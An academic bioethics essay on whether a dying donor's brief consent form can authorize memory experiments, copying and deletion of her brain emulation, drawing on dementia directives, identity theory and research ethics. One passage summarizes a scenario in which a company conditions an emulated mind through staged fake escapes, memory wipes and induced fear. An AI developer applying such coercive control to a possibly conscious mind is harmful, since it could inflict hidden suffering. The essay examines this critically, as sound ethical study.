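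Ruth had capacity when she signed, but the institute might find that hard to prove after nineteen years. *Advance directives in German memory clinics* reports that people often question afterwards whether a patient with dementia had capacity when they wrote a directive. Clinicians don't always agree about capacity even when the patient is in front of them. Hart cites a study in which 99 psychiatrists assessed whether the same patient could give informed consent, and about 40 per cent said yes and 60 per cent no. Clinicians could easily have disagreed about Ruth too, because she was dying and in pain, so the staff should have recorded an assessment of her capacity when she signed.

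The form does much worse on information. Ruth did not receive even type disclosure, since "cognitive enhancement" is a goal and the phrase doesn't mention copying, editing or deletion. She dealt directly with the institute, as Heinrichs would want, which helps, but the relationship lasted only three weeks, and neither she nor the staff understood how the experiments would affect an emulation. Dworkin's test is no easier to pass. He requires an actual past decision made with the later circumstances in mind, rather than a guess about what would suit the person's character, so the institute can't pass the test by saying that Ruth was generous and loved science.

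Better drafting would solve only part of this problem. Alzheimer's disease has a fairly well-known course, and people living with it have described what it is like. Someone writing a directive can read their accounts and correct at least some of the mistakes that worry Dresser. Nobody has yet lived as an emulation, so Ruth could not have learned from anyone's experience, and the staff could not have told her whether people adapt.

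If the scan preserved Ruth's memories of her last weeks, the emulation may remember signing the form and could explain what she took "cognitive enhancement" to mean. It would be a better witness than her children, although not a neutral one. But the institute could then also ask the emulation whether it agrees to the experiment.

The German and Helsinki limits on risk would rule out the memory experiment. The experiment offers the instances no benefit, and being unable to stop remembering and being deleted after a day are each more than a minimal burden. Buller or Jongsma and van de Vathorst might allow a higher risk for someone who had knowingly chosen it, but the institute would still have to show that Ruth knew what she was choosing.

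Researchers working with people who have severe dementia have to look for signs of dissent, such as pulling an arm away from a needle. The emulation can speak, so it can object in words, but if nobody has told it about the experiment, its failure to object is not evidence that it agrees.

The remaining condition is that the person has lost capacity. An emulation that works as intended doesn't meet it, because a faithful copy of Ruth's mind could make decisions as well as she could. A directive is meant for someone researchers can no longer ask, so Ruth's form would not take effect as a directive even if she had written it perfectly. Dworkin, who gives earlier choices more authority than anyone else in this dispute does, would agree, because an emulation that refuses is in the same position as the Jehovah's Witness who pleads for blood with a clear head.

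The institute might object that Dworkin means something more demanding by capacity. He describes it as an ability to give structure to a continuing life, and says that a patient with occasional lucid spells doesn't have it. An instance that exists for one simulated day has no continuing life to structure. But the instance lacks time rather than the ability. A competent patient with a day to live can still refuse to join a trial, and the instance has only a day because the team intends to delete it.

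A better argument for the institute is that people also give ordinary consent in advance, so Ruth's signature may remain valid until the emulation withdraws it. A volunteer who signs on Monday for a scan on Friday has capacity on both days and doesn't have to sign again. But the volunteer was told about that particular scan, remembers agreeing to it and can call to cancel. If the institute treats the form as ordinary consent, Ruth needed detailed information about the experiments before signing, and she never received it. General information is acceptable in a directive largely because there will be no later chance to explain the details, but researchers could explain them to a working emulation.

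The team also could not bring the form into force by pausing the emulation or editing it until it no longer understood the question. A doctor who sedated a competent patient in order to rely on her advance directive would be evading the need for her consent, and a team that paused or edited the emulation for that purpose would be doing the same.

Directives could still be useful in two situations. First, an unfinished or damaged emulation may be unable to decide anything, and Ruth's instructions might then carry some weight. Second, a working emulation might want to volunteer for a change that could leave it confused. Before the change, the emulation could write its own directive, specifying how much confusion it would accept and when the team must restore its earlier state. It would know far more than Ruth did about what it was risking.

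## Is the emulation the donor or another person?

An advance directive only makes sense if researchers later apply it to the person who signed it. With dementia that seems safe to assume, because the patient still has the same body. Ruth's emulation has her memories and way of talking, but her body is gone and technicians sliced up her brain. If the emulation is Ruth, her form is advance consent to something that will happen to her. If it is someone new, she made a decision for another person, which makes her more like a parent enrolling a child in a trial than like a volunteer.

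Researchers treat volunteering oneself very differently from volunteering someone else. At 71, Ruth could have volunteered for a painful study that offered her no benefit. She could not have volunteered her adult daughter, and if she'd had a young child, she could have enrolled the child only in much safer research.

The dispute is about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Twins who are exactly alike are still two people. A good emulation would resemble Ruth, but philosophers disagree about whether resemblance could be enough to make it her.

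### Did Ruth survive the scan?

The emulation is the donor according to psychological-continuity views, the most popular family of theories of personal identity. On these views, a later person is the same as an earlier one if their mental states resemble and depend on the earlier person's, as the donor's beliefs on Tuesday depended on those she had on Monday. The emulation remembers the donor's childhood because the donor remembered it and the scan preserved the memory.

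Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that copying is a problem for this view. The memory experiment starts twenty instances from one saved state, and each has an equally good claim to be Ruth, but one person can't be twenty people. Defenders of the view usually respond that Ruth survives only if she has a single continuer. A lone emulation would then be Ruth until the team started more instances from it, when she would cease to exist and be replaced by twenty new people with her memories. Her form would count as consent for herself only until the morning of the experiment. Olson finds the rule arbitrary, since starting a second instance does nothing to the first.

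He also imagines two societies with the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. One wants a replica to interrogate, to spare the real man. The other wants to bring Wittgenstein himself back. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. Likewise, no technical choice the institute makes when starting one emulation could ensure that the result is Ruth or that it isn't.

Olson himself thinks people are material things, probably organisms or perhaps brains, and that a material thing lasts only if some of its matter carries over. A body can replace its atoms gradually but not all at once, and telegraphing a description of a dog doesn't send the dog. The scan took information from Ruth's brain but none of its matter, so on his view Ruth died at 71 and the emulation is someone else who seems to remember being her. Defenders of uploading can reply that a person is related to her body as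 a statue is to its clay, and could come to be made of something else. Olson answers that this merely asserts that people can survive without material continuity, though his opponents could make much the same objection to his claim that material continuity is necessary.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that survival matters less than people suppose. Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019) discusses his example of a machine that destroys someone and builds two replicas elsewhere. Parfit held that the original person would be neither replica but should regard the outcome as about as good as ordinary survival, because both replicas continue that person's psychology. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* reaches a similar conclusion about a dying patient who uploads his mind through brain surgery. He is dead as an organism, and the resulting mind isn't numerically identical to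 his, but what matters to him may have persisted.

For Parfit, Ruth had reason to care about her emulation nearly as much as about herself. That alone doesn't give her authority over it, because a mother may care that much about her daughter and still can't volunteer her for experiments. Someone who follows Parfit could answer that Ruth's authority over her own future also came from psychological continuity. Her authority would then come in degrees, and would be weakest over the instances that the experiments had changed most.

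Parfit's view is also awkward for donors who sign because they hope to live on. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that uploading can preserve a person only if identity consists only of certain patterns, and that on this account personal survival isn't what matters. Such a donor would be accepting risks for something that, by her own theory, has no special importance.

On branching views, a person can have several continuers. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* explains this by distinguishing a type from its tokens, such as a novel from its printed copies. Ruth would be the type, and each instance a token of her. Olson's objection to a related view is that a pattern can't think or change, and only the things that have it can. This objection matters for consent because, even if all twenty instances are Ruth, any pain is felt in one of them and not in the others.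 *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly holds that two systems running the same structure are two conscious processes, just as two similar brains don't make one person.

People who accept branching disagree about deletion. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some, including Cerullo, think that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating it would be a death. Others think identity lies mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be permissible if the memories persist. When the team deletes the twenty instances at the end of the day, it has killed twenty people on the first view, while on the second Ruth may have lost only a day.

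### Do twenty copies count as one?

Kent asks whether repeating a life adds value. In his thought experiment, several 21-year-olds are dying, and there is just time to scan their brains. Programmers can then run many different people once each, or run one of them, Alice, many times. Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious, that they remain the people scanned, and that every run of Alice is identical and isolated from the world. "Replication futility" is the view that further runs of Alice add nothing, and "replication inferiority" is the weaker view that they add less than new people would. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices is less good than creating a billion different people, and he argues that tiny differences between the runs would hardly change this.

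Kent's argument is a weak basis for a custodian to conclude that harming twenty Ruths is little worse than harming one, because its examples are lives worth living. Applied to suffering, replication futility would make a thousand identical days of misery no worse than a single day, which is much harder to believe. The argument also requires the copies to be nearly identical, and the memory experiment gives each instance a different setting to make them differ. These differences can be large, since one instance may be unable to stop remembering while another feels normal.

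### The "someone else" objection

Philosophers have already argued about whether an advance directive can bind a different person. *Descendants and Advance Directives* credits Dresser with first stating the objection that it can't, which Allen Buchanan called the "slavery argument" and David DeGrazia the "someone-else problem". *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives* (Gligorov and Vitrano, 2011) quotes the version by Buchanan and Dan Brock. In that version, a directive has moral authority only if the signer and the patient are the same person, but the illness that brings it into effect may mean they no longer are. Gligorov and Vitrano compare a directive to a promise, which can commit only the person who makes it.

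A patient with dementia loses much of her psychology but keeps her body. An emulation keeps the donor's psychology without the body, so the standard replies work quite differently for it.

Buchanan and Brock suggest requiring only a little psychological continuity for identity. Nearly every living patient would then count as the same person as before, except those so badly damaged that they are no longer persons. Buchanan, in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, uses this to argue that there is no new person whose life has to be weighed against the patient's earlier wishes. Ruth's emulation would easily meet the standard. But if it isn't Ruth, the institute can't use Buchanan's argument, because a working emulation is plainly somebody.

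DeGrazia replies that we are human animals, and that the patient in the hospital bed is the same animal that signed the directive. This preserves the directive's authority in dementia but not the authority of Ruth's form, because no animal survived the scan. Buchanan and Brock also point out that some of a person's concerns outlast them, which is why a will remains valid after death. But a will disposes of property, so it can't leave a person to an institute.

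Gligorov and Vitrano would ask how similar the patient is to the person who signed the directive, rather than whether they are the same person. They describe Jenny, who at 18 still has many of the memories and goals she had at 12. At 35 she remembers being 18 well, but has little in common with the 12-year-old. They think a directive should lose authority when illness has made the patient too unlike the person who signed it.

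This test favours the institute at first. When the emulation starts, it may resemble Ruth at 71 more closely than Ruth at 60 did. But enhancement experiments change memory, mood and motivation, which are part of what makes it similar to her. If the team keeps editing one instance for a year, it will be relying on a consent form signed by someone that instance no longer resembles.

### Vulnerability without consent

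If the emulation is a new person, Chomanski argues, its makers have imposed a serious vulnerability on someone who could neither accept nor reject it. He uses a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. The emulation needs a running computer, and only the institute can provide one. Airline passengers accept this kind of dependence too, but Chomanski thinks theirs is unobjectionable partly because they chose it. Small children don't choose their dependence but grow out of it, whereas an emulation with an adult mind might stay dependent for as long as it exists.

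Chomanski allows that building emulations may sometimes be permissible. He imagines a genie who offers to let a man called Balthasar turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, on the condition that Balthasar alone will hold a remote control that can kill the child or alter its mind. Accepting is permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy cruelty. The real world is somewhere in between, so whether accepting is permissible here depends on what we can expect the person with the control to do.

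Chomanski doubts that licences or ethics boards would provide enough protection, because the people who run them are as fallible as the scientists. He prefers competing protection agencies, which emulations would pay from their earnings and could leave if dissatisfied. This might work for an emulation with a job, but one that only takes memory tests earns nothing, and it can't hire an agency if the institute controls whom it talks to.

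In a footnote, Chomanski says that things would be easier if the procedure preserved identity, because people could contract with an agency before they were emulated. Ruth would then be more like the airline passenger, because she would have accepted the dependence herself. But a passenger can count on the pilot also wanting to land safely. Ruth made no contract with anyone to protect her from the institute, and nobody suggested one.

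### Deciding for someone new

People have much less freedom to consent to research for someone else than for themselves. The Declaration of Helsinki lets them consent for another person only if the research is likely to benefit the participant or poses minimal risk, and it puts participants' rights and interests ahead of the search for knowledge.

The American rules on research with children, in the Code of Federal Regulations, are more detailed. Parents may permit studies with minimal risk, which means no more risk than a child meets in daily life or at a routine check-up. If the risk is higher, the study must offer the child a direct benefit that justifies it. A narrow exception covers studies that carry slightly more than minimal risk and are likely to yield vital knowledge about a condition the child has. Any other study needs special federal approval after expert review. Researchers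 must also generally get the agreement of children who are old enough to give it.

The memory experiment already fails the Helsinki limits and would fail these too. The narrow exception wouldn't help because the instances have no condition to study. Ruth would also be a poor proxy because she died nineteen years before the experiment began, so she couldn't watch how the instances were coping and withdraw them from the study, as a parent can for a child.

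The institute might reply that existence is itself the benefit, since the instance would not exist without the experiment, and a day of life with some risk may be better than no life at all. This raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem, in which an act seems to wrong someone who would not exist without it.

A couple might conceive a child in order to enrol it in a dangerous drug trial, and say truthfully that they would otherwise have had no children. Even if the child grew up glad to be alive, an ethics board wouldn't count its life as a benefit of the trial, because once the child exists, the couple can choose not to enrol it. Likewise, the institute can run an instance and leave its settings alone. The institute may say it would never have paid to run an unaltered instance, but this doesn't excuse the experiment, just as the couple's claim doesn't excuse enrolling the child.

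The benefit of existing might still offset risks that can't be separated from it. Chomanski's genie case suggests this, because Balthasar may sometimes accept a vulnerability that comes with the child's life. But accepting the remote control doesn't entitle him to experiment with it. Some philosophers would reject even this offset because they doubt that existing can make someone better off, since a person who never existed couldn't have been worse off. On any theory, a single day spent memorising names is a small benefit to weigh against the risk.

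### What people who plan to be preserved believe

People who arrange to have their bodies or brains preserved disagree about whether an emulation would be them. Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that about half of respondents thought a digital copy made by destroying their brain would be them in the ways that matter, and 43 per cent said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after such an upload as about themselves today. But about 45 per cent didn't believe that a non-organic system could be conscious. The survey had 244 respondents, largely from online cryonics communities, according to Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists*.

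One scenario in the survey is close to Ruth's. Respondents imagined waking up in a repaired body and learning that others were using simulated copies of their mind to run space probes and drones. Among those who found this plausible, a third were very bothered by it.

Practitioners are more confident. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 people who work in preservation, out of 46 invited, whether an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival, for themselves or for someone they knew who had signed up. Sixteen said yes or leaned that way, five said no or leaned against it, and one was unsure. People who work in the field have a reason to be hopeful, however.

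Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive as an emulation. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of philosophers in which 40.1 per cent thought that a teletransporter, which rebuilds a traveller from new matter, would kill the traveller, and 35.2 per cent thought the traveller would survive. In a separate question, respondents were asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and 54.2 per cent answered death and 27.5 per cent survival.

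The institute could ask the emulation whether it is Ruth. The answer would be good evidence of what Ruth thought about uploading before she died, but very weak evidence of whether she was right. If she believed she would survive as an emulation, a faithful emulation would go on believing that, and if she was sceptical, it would be dismayed to learn what it was.

### A donor who is 60 per cent sure

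Suppose Daniel, another donor, has read about emulation for years and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his emulation will be him. Staff describe an experiment on motivation that has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the emulation in lasting distress. Daniel understands the risk and signs the consent form.

Daniel estimates a 6 per cent chance that he will suffer and a 4 per cent chance that someone else will. He is entitled to accept the first risk, but he can't accept the second on behalf of a person who never agreed to anything.

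The problem doesn't average out over many donors. If fifty people like Daniel sign and the institute runs the experiment on one emulation of each, it should expect about five emulations to end up in distress. All five consented if psychological continuity is enough for identity, and none did if identity requires a continuing body, so the institute can't count three as having consented and two as not. Recruiting more donors only raises the number of people who may have been harmed without their consent.

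The 60 per cent is also only Daniel's estimate. His confidence may explain why he was willing to sign, but the institute needs its own reasons for thinking the emulation is him. If a signed consent form had a 60 per cent chance of belonging to a sedated patient, a surgeon would wait for the patient to wake up and ask, unless it was an emergency. The institute can likewise ask a working emulation.

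For a very safe experiment, it hardly matters whether the emulation is Daniel, because he could reasonably have agreed to the experiment on someone else's behalf. His signature makes a difference only when the experiment is too risky for a proxy to approve, and then the institute is relying entirely on the emulation being him.

New discoveries could also change the odds after he has signed. Kent compares identity with fatherhood. Before anyone understood genetics, people could reasonably have called a man a child's father if he acted as the father and others accepted him as one. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people and legal systems care about. A science of consciousness might reveal a similar fact about identity, and in Ruth's case there would have been nineteen years for that to happen.

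### What the signature amounts to

| View | Who the emulation is | What Ruth's signature amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, one instance | Ruth | Her own consent in advance, for whatever she understood |
| Psychological continuity without branching, twenty instances | Twenty new people | A decision for others, within the limits on proxies |
| Biological or material continuity | Someone new | Permission to use her remains, and a proxy decision she can't supervise |
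| Parfit | Nobody identical to her, but someone who continues what mattered | At most, authority that weakens as the experiments change the emulation |
| Branching | Ruth, in every instance | A past decision that each instance shares, though none can consent for another |

The branching view seems to favour the institute most, since every instance can remember signing. But it also changes what Ruth would have had to accept. Frozen Futures discusses someone who promises to repay $50 in 200 years and by then exists as 1,000 simulations. Perhaps one of them owes the money, perhaps each does, or perhaps none does. Consent to risk raises a similar puzzle. Suppose Ruth had agreed to a one-in-ten chance of serious harm, thinking of herself as one person. If the team runs twenty instances and each faces that risk independently, the chance that at least one is seriously harmed is about 88 per cent.

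## What may be done before the emulation can be asked?

Asking a working emulation what it wants would settle many doubts about Ruth's form, but the institute has to calibrate the emulation first, and years may pass before it can answer. Until then, the form is the only statement the institute has from the person whose brain this was.

The engineers would probably run parts of the brain before trying the whole. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes some of what could go wrong. If the simulation moves forward in time steps that are too large, neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't. If the software misses connections while tracing the scan, the emulation may lose memories, as people do in retrograde amnesia. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that an emulation that behaves wrongly shows researchers what to measure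 next. A bad run of Ruth's brain could therefore improve the next donor's emulation without benefiting whoever experienced it.

### Emma's consent and Ruth's

Bradley and Saad imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds an emulation called Emma from thousands of volunteers' scans. Emma goes through an extreme version of this stage. Once she can think coherently, OpenMind begins to shape her goals. It stages situations for her, including fake escapes, and when she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. One phase lasts about ten million years for Emma and just under two years for the company, which routinely deletes whole copies of her along the way.

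OpenMind could try to make up for this by giving the finished Emma a very pleasant life. Bradley and Saad reply that a generous gift to a stranger doesn't repair a theft from someone else. Likewise, if the versions Ruth's institute discards can suffer, and each is a separate subject, the institute can't compensate them by treating the final one well.

Bradley and Saad also consider whether OpenMind could rely on Emma's own consent, and give four reasons for doubt. One, the start-up problem, is that Emma can't consent to the process that makes her able to consent. A donor's signature helps here, because Ruth decided before the process began, with a mind that no engineer had altered. But this solves the problem only if the emulation is Ruth. If it is someone else, Ruth had only a proxy's narrower authority.

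Consent must also be informed, and OpenMind can't inform Emma because its safety tests work only if she is deceived. The institute's staff had no reason to deceive Ruth and were honest with her, but they couldn't inform her either, because they didn't know what calibration would be like.

OpenMind could adjust Emma until she agreed. Bradley and Saad find it dubious to engineer someone's consent to severe harm that mainly benefits other people. They would want much stronger evidence that such consent was genuine, as they would if someone offered a kidney to a stranger. Nobody engineered Ruth's signature, but the institute could still engineer the emulation's agreement. The team might even do this by accident. If it keeps the versions that seem calm and cooperative and discards the ones that seem disturbed, it may end up with a version that never objects.

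Finally, Emma changes so much that her agreement at one point doesn't show that she still agrees later. Ruth's emulation may also change a great deal during calibration, and because Ruth is dead, nobody can ask her whether she would still agree.

OpenMind's volunteers can authorize even less for Emma than Ruth can for her emulation. Suppose 3,000 of them signed forms like Ruth's. None could plausibly claim that Emma would be them, and she won't remember signing anything. Each volunteer would therefore be deciding for someone new, and 3,000 people have no more right than one to volunteer a stranger. Their conditions might also conflict. If forty of them ruled out military work, OpenMind couldn't apply that condition to only part of Emma. Averaging also makes her early states less coherent, so this weaker consent would have to cover a longer and probably worse calibration.

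### Research on patients who can't answer

Emergency doctors often have to study treatments on people they can't ask. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* cites a British trial in intensive care in which only 2.6 per cent of participants could give informed consent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed some emergency trials without consent since 1996, under what FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) calls a "narrow exception". According to eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, an ethics board can approve such a trial only if:

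- the patients' lives are in danger and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients are too ill to consent, treatment must begin before researchers can get consent from a representative, and there was no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance;
- taking part could benefit the patients directly, animal and other earlier studies support this, and the risks are reasonable;
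- the trial could not practicably go ahead without the exception.

The researchers must also consult the community, announce their plans publicly and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. Patients must learn as soon as feasible that they are in a trial and can leave without penalty. If a patient dies before the researchers reach a representative or relative, the researchers should still tell one of them about the trial if they can.

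A partly calibrated emulation resembles an unconscious patient, since it can't answer and may be worse off if the team does nothing. But doctors can't ask cardiac arrest patients for consent in advance, because nobody can predict who they will be. The institute knew the donor was Ruth and had three weeks to talk to her about calibration, so it can't use the emergency exception to excuse a vague consent form.

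The institute would also be creating the emergency itself. A scan on a disk is in no danger, and the team could wait ten years to start it. That makes the requirement for earlier studies especially important. Before starting Ruth's emulation, the institute should be able to show that its method has brought animal emulations to a stable state without long periods of apparent distress.

Under deferred consent, which researchers use in Britain and elsewhere, doctors enrol the patient first and seek consent afterwards. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research in Patients* explains that the doctors must follow criteria in a protocol that an ethics committee has already approved. The treatment is usually over by the time the patient can answer, so, as *Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research* notes, the patient is generally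 agreeing only to further data collection.

The patient's later "yes" doesn't mean she consented to the treatment when she received it. Doctors could justify giving it because it might have helped her and there was no time to ask. Similarly, a competent emulation could let the team continue, but it couldn't consent for the versions the team had already discarded.

*Guidance to inform research recruitment processes for studies involving critically ill patients* advises staff to begin by acknowledging what the patient has been through, and to explain early why nobody asked for the patient's consent beforehand. Ruth's emulation should get the same explanation as soon as it can understand one, along with how many versions came before it and what happened to them.

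### A guardian for a new mind

Until the emulation can be asked, someone other than Ruth could speak for it. Martine Rothblatt proposes this in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about "mindclones", conscious software copies of particular people. Rothblatt argues that because nobody can decide whether to be born, somebody else has to consent, as parents do when a newborn needs experimental treatment. A guardian or an ethics board could consent for a mindclone, as long as they cared more about its interests than about the success of the experiment.

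In Rothblatt's proposal, engineers would build reasoning, emotion and memory separately, then join them with a "consciousness bridge". They would first seek approval for a small, brief connection and then for larger ones, much as drug companies begin with tiny doses. If their instruments detected a serious problem, they would put the mindclone into "sleep-mode".

Some of this would help Ruth's emulation, such as short early runs and having someone whose job is to object. But Ruth's memories and emotions depend on many of the same cells, so the team couldn't perfect one before switching on the other. Sleep-mode also works only if the instruments can detect suffering. Bradley and Saad point out that an emulation in training may enter states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscience might be little help. They add that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering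 than suffering itself.

Rothblatt is less worried about this because she thinks pain before the bridge could "hurt like hell" without anyone there to suffer it. She makes much the same claim about most animals, and it is hard to believe. A guardian who agreed with her might approve the worst runs before the emulation could protest. She accepts that "some tortured minds may be created inadvertently" and compares this to discovering a drug's side effects after it has been approved. She also expects the first mindclones to have little formal protection, because regulators will see them only as code.

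A guardian would also need to be independent of the institute. In British emergency research, a member of the medical team can stand in for an absent relative only if they aren't involved in the study. An ethics board appointed by the institute would be a poor substitute for a parent, and Chomanski distrusts any single body with that much power over an emulation. Even a good guardian would have only a proxy's authority, so they could approve calibration that was likely to help but couldn't volunteer the emulation for the memory experiment.

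Rothblatt offers donor consent as an alternative. She thinks a mindclone and its original are the same person, so agreeing to be copied is like agreeing to plastic surgery. Her argument would help Ruth's institute only if she is right about identity and the donor knew the risks as fully as researchers could explain them. For software minds that aren't copies of anyone, Rothblatt wants a slower process with more review, which would presumably apply to Emma too.

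### Can it wait?

Emergency rules and guardianship let people act for someone who can't answer, but they don't justify avoiding asking them. The team should therefore postpone any procedure that can wait until the emulation is able to decide. If a procedure can't wait, the team should go ahead only if it is likely to help this emulation become able to decide or to relieve its suffering, and there is no gentler way to do so.

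Suppose the half-tuned emulation falls into something like a seizure, and the engineers want to strengthen the simulated connections that damp down activity. The emulation can't give permission until the problem is fixed, so they should make the change without it. Ruth's form gives them some support, since she knew that the institute hoped to run her scan. If they need a week to find the right correction, they should pause the emulation until then, since it presumably feels nothing while paused.

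The memory experiment can wait, because the emulation doesn't need a better memory than Ruth's to decide whether it wants one. The team can save the emulation's state and make the same comparison next year. Some emergency treatments may work only if doctors give them within hours, but a saved emulation has no such deadline, so the institute could hardly ever claim that an enhancement was urgent. The one exception is if the emulation forgets each question before it can answer, since improving its memory enough for it to make decisions counts as calibration.

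Suppose psychiatrists want to keep the emulation in a dream-like state for a month in the hope of learning about psychosis. They can't get its permission first, because by the time it is well enough to consent, it will no longer be in that state. But the study would prolong its confusion for other people's benefit, so the team should refuse. Researchers may well propose such studies. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 paper on a simulation of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, which remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on living people, had no limits. That simulation was nothing like a whole emulation, but researchers could bring the same attitude to one.

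It is harder to say where calibration ends. The scan may not show what Ruth's usual mood was, but the team has to choose a setting. Linssen and Koene judge an emulation by how closely it matches the original, so if the donor had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. By that standard, the team should aim for Ruth's ordinary mood, even if she was rather gloomy, and offer a more cheerful setting later. This may seem unkind, and a guardian could reasonably approve relief from severe distress. But making Ruth permanently more cheerful would be an enhancement, and the emulation can decide about that for itself.

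### Knowing when it can answer

Linssen and Koene suggest checking an emulation at several levels. Engineers would compare the firing of its neurons with recordings from real brains. Psychologists would give it standard tests of memory, planning, language and other skills, and ask about events that only the donor would remember. They might do this right after the upload, because losing a biological body could soon change the emulation's personality and goals. The institute would need Ruth's scores for comparison, so it should have tested her while she was alive. Linssen and Koene admit that there is no agreed set of tests or pass mark, and that passing even a comprehensive set wouldn't prove that the copy was faithful. Koene (2025) adds in *From Structure to Self* that the standard for success depends on one's philosophy of mind.

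The duty to ask begins when the emulation has the capacity to consent, so the team doesn't have to settle first whether it is a faithful copy of Ruth. An emulation missing ten years of Ruth's memories would be a poor copy, but it might still be able to refuse tomorrow's experiment. A faithful emulation of someone with advanced dementia might not be able to. Rothblatt (2008) points out that psychologists already judge whether patients are competent to consent, although nobody can look directly into another person's mind.

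Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, describes a vicious circle in research on AI systems that might be conscious. Researchers can't tell whether a system is able to consent without testing it, but they need consent for tests that might hurt it, such as cutting off all input to see whether it shows distress. The problem is much less serious for Ruth's emulation, because assessing its capacity to consent would mostly involve talking to it. Wolfson also warns that a system's refusal may be programmed and mean no more than a thermostat switching off the heating. This is a weaker reason to dismiss the emulation's refusals, since they presumably come from the same processes that led Ruth to refuse things.

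Two of Wolfson's safeguards would suit the institute. Any system that shows signs of inner experience gets an independent advocate, whatever it seems to agree to, and research stops automatically if its refusals suggest that it is becoming able to consent. The institute needs such rules because it has a motive to decide that the emulation lacks the capacity to consent, which would let the team keep relying on Ruth's form. Outside assessors should therefore test that capacity on dates they chose before the first run.

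Some emulations may never gain capacity, but the institute would still owe them the duty of care that Sandberg describes. According to Live Science, it is uncertain whether researchers could put such an emulation into storage while they tried to make a better version. Under the emergency rule, if a patient remains incapacitated, a representative or relative is given the information and can withdraw the patient. An impaired emulation should have someone with the same power. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes a warning that such minds would have "no representatives in any ethics committee".

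The team could keep adjusting an impaired emulation as long as it had a reasonable hope of helping. Once that hope was gone, the emulation would be a patient with a permanent disability, and the limits on proxy consent would still apply. The institute couldn't treat the emulation's inability to answer as permission for the experiments it had postponed. Any instructions Ruth had left about pausing or deletion would matter most, much as an advance directive does. Without them, the guardian would have to choose between running the emulation with whatever comforts the team could provide, pausing it in the hope of a better repair, and ending it. The institute should decide who will pay for that care before it starts the first run.

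## Can the emulation refuse what the donor agreed to?

Suppose calibration has gone well and outside assessors agree that Ruth's emulation has capacity. A staff member explains the memory experiment to it, including the twenty instances and their deletion at the end of the day, and it refuses. The staff member then shows it the form that mentions cognitive enhancement, which it remembers signing, and it refuses again.

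The institute doesn't have to find out whether the emulation is Ruth, because the same conclusion follows on both views:

1. A competent person may withdraw from research at any time, whatever they agreed to earlier.
2. Nobody may enrol a competent person in research on someone else's say-so.
3. The emulation is competent, and it is either Ruth or somebody else.
4. If it is Ruth, it has Ruth's right to withdraw and has just used it.
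5. If it is somebody else, it never agreed to anything, and Ruth could not agree for it.
6. Either way, the team may not run the experiment on it.

Theories on which identity comes in degrees don't help the institute. If the emulation inherits only part of Ruth's authority, that part includes the power to change her mind, and nobody at the institute inherits the rest. If every instance is Ruth, each of them can leave. Daniel was only 60 per cent sure that his emulation would be him, but its refusal would be decisive whether or not he was right.

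### How firm is the right to withdraw?

The first step is the most open to challenge, and the right to withdraw was not always as broad as it is now. *The Nuremberg Code*, which came out of the war crimes trials after the Second World War, lets subjects end an experiment when they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. Read strictly, this would release an instance that couldn't bear to continue, but not one that was only bored with memorising names. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki goes further and requires researchers to tell volunteers that they can withdraw at any time without reprisal. In the United States, federal regulations prohibit written or oral consent from including provisions in which subjects waive their legal rights (Resnik and Parasidis, 2013, *Waiving legal rights in research*). An ethics board would probably have struck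 out a clause in Ruth's form that gave up her emulation's right to leave.

Chwang (2008), in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, disputes the consensus that research participants cannot give up their right to withdraw. He argues that we should normally presume people can give up their rights, because allowing this isn't wrongly coercive and the paternalistic case for forbidding it fails. He then considers whether the right to withdraw is an exception, for instance because researchers might exploit people who waive it, and concludes that volunteers may sometimes waive it.

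This argument has some force, since adults bind themselves in many other ways and a trial can lose much of its value when volunteers drop out. But it would help the institute only in a narrow case. Ruth's form contains no waiver, and she had no idea what experiments her emulation would be unable to leave. Even if Daniel signed an explicit waiver after reading a full description of the experiment, the waiver could bind his emulation only if the emulation was him, so the institute would again be relying on his 60 per cent.

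A waiver would also take more from an emulation than from a person. If a human volunteer breaks a promise to finish a trial, the researchers can complain and perhaps claim money, but they can't force her to continue. They can continue an experiment on an unwilling emulation by leaving it running.

### Employees and soldiers

Contract law treats broken promises to work in much the same way. If a singer walks out halfway through a season, an American court may make her pay for the theatre's losses, but it won't ordinarily order her to sing. Forced work is too close to servitude, and a judge can hardly supervise the quality of a resentful performance. The emulation owns nothing, so the institute could never collect money from it, but that doesn't entitle the institute to force it to take part, just as a theatre can't force a penniless singer to perform.

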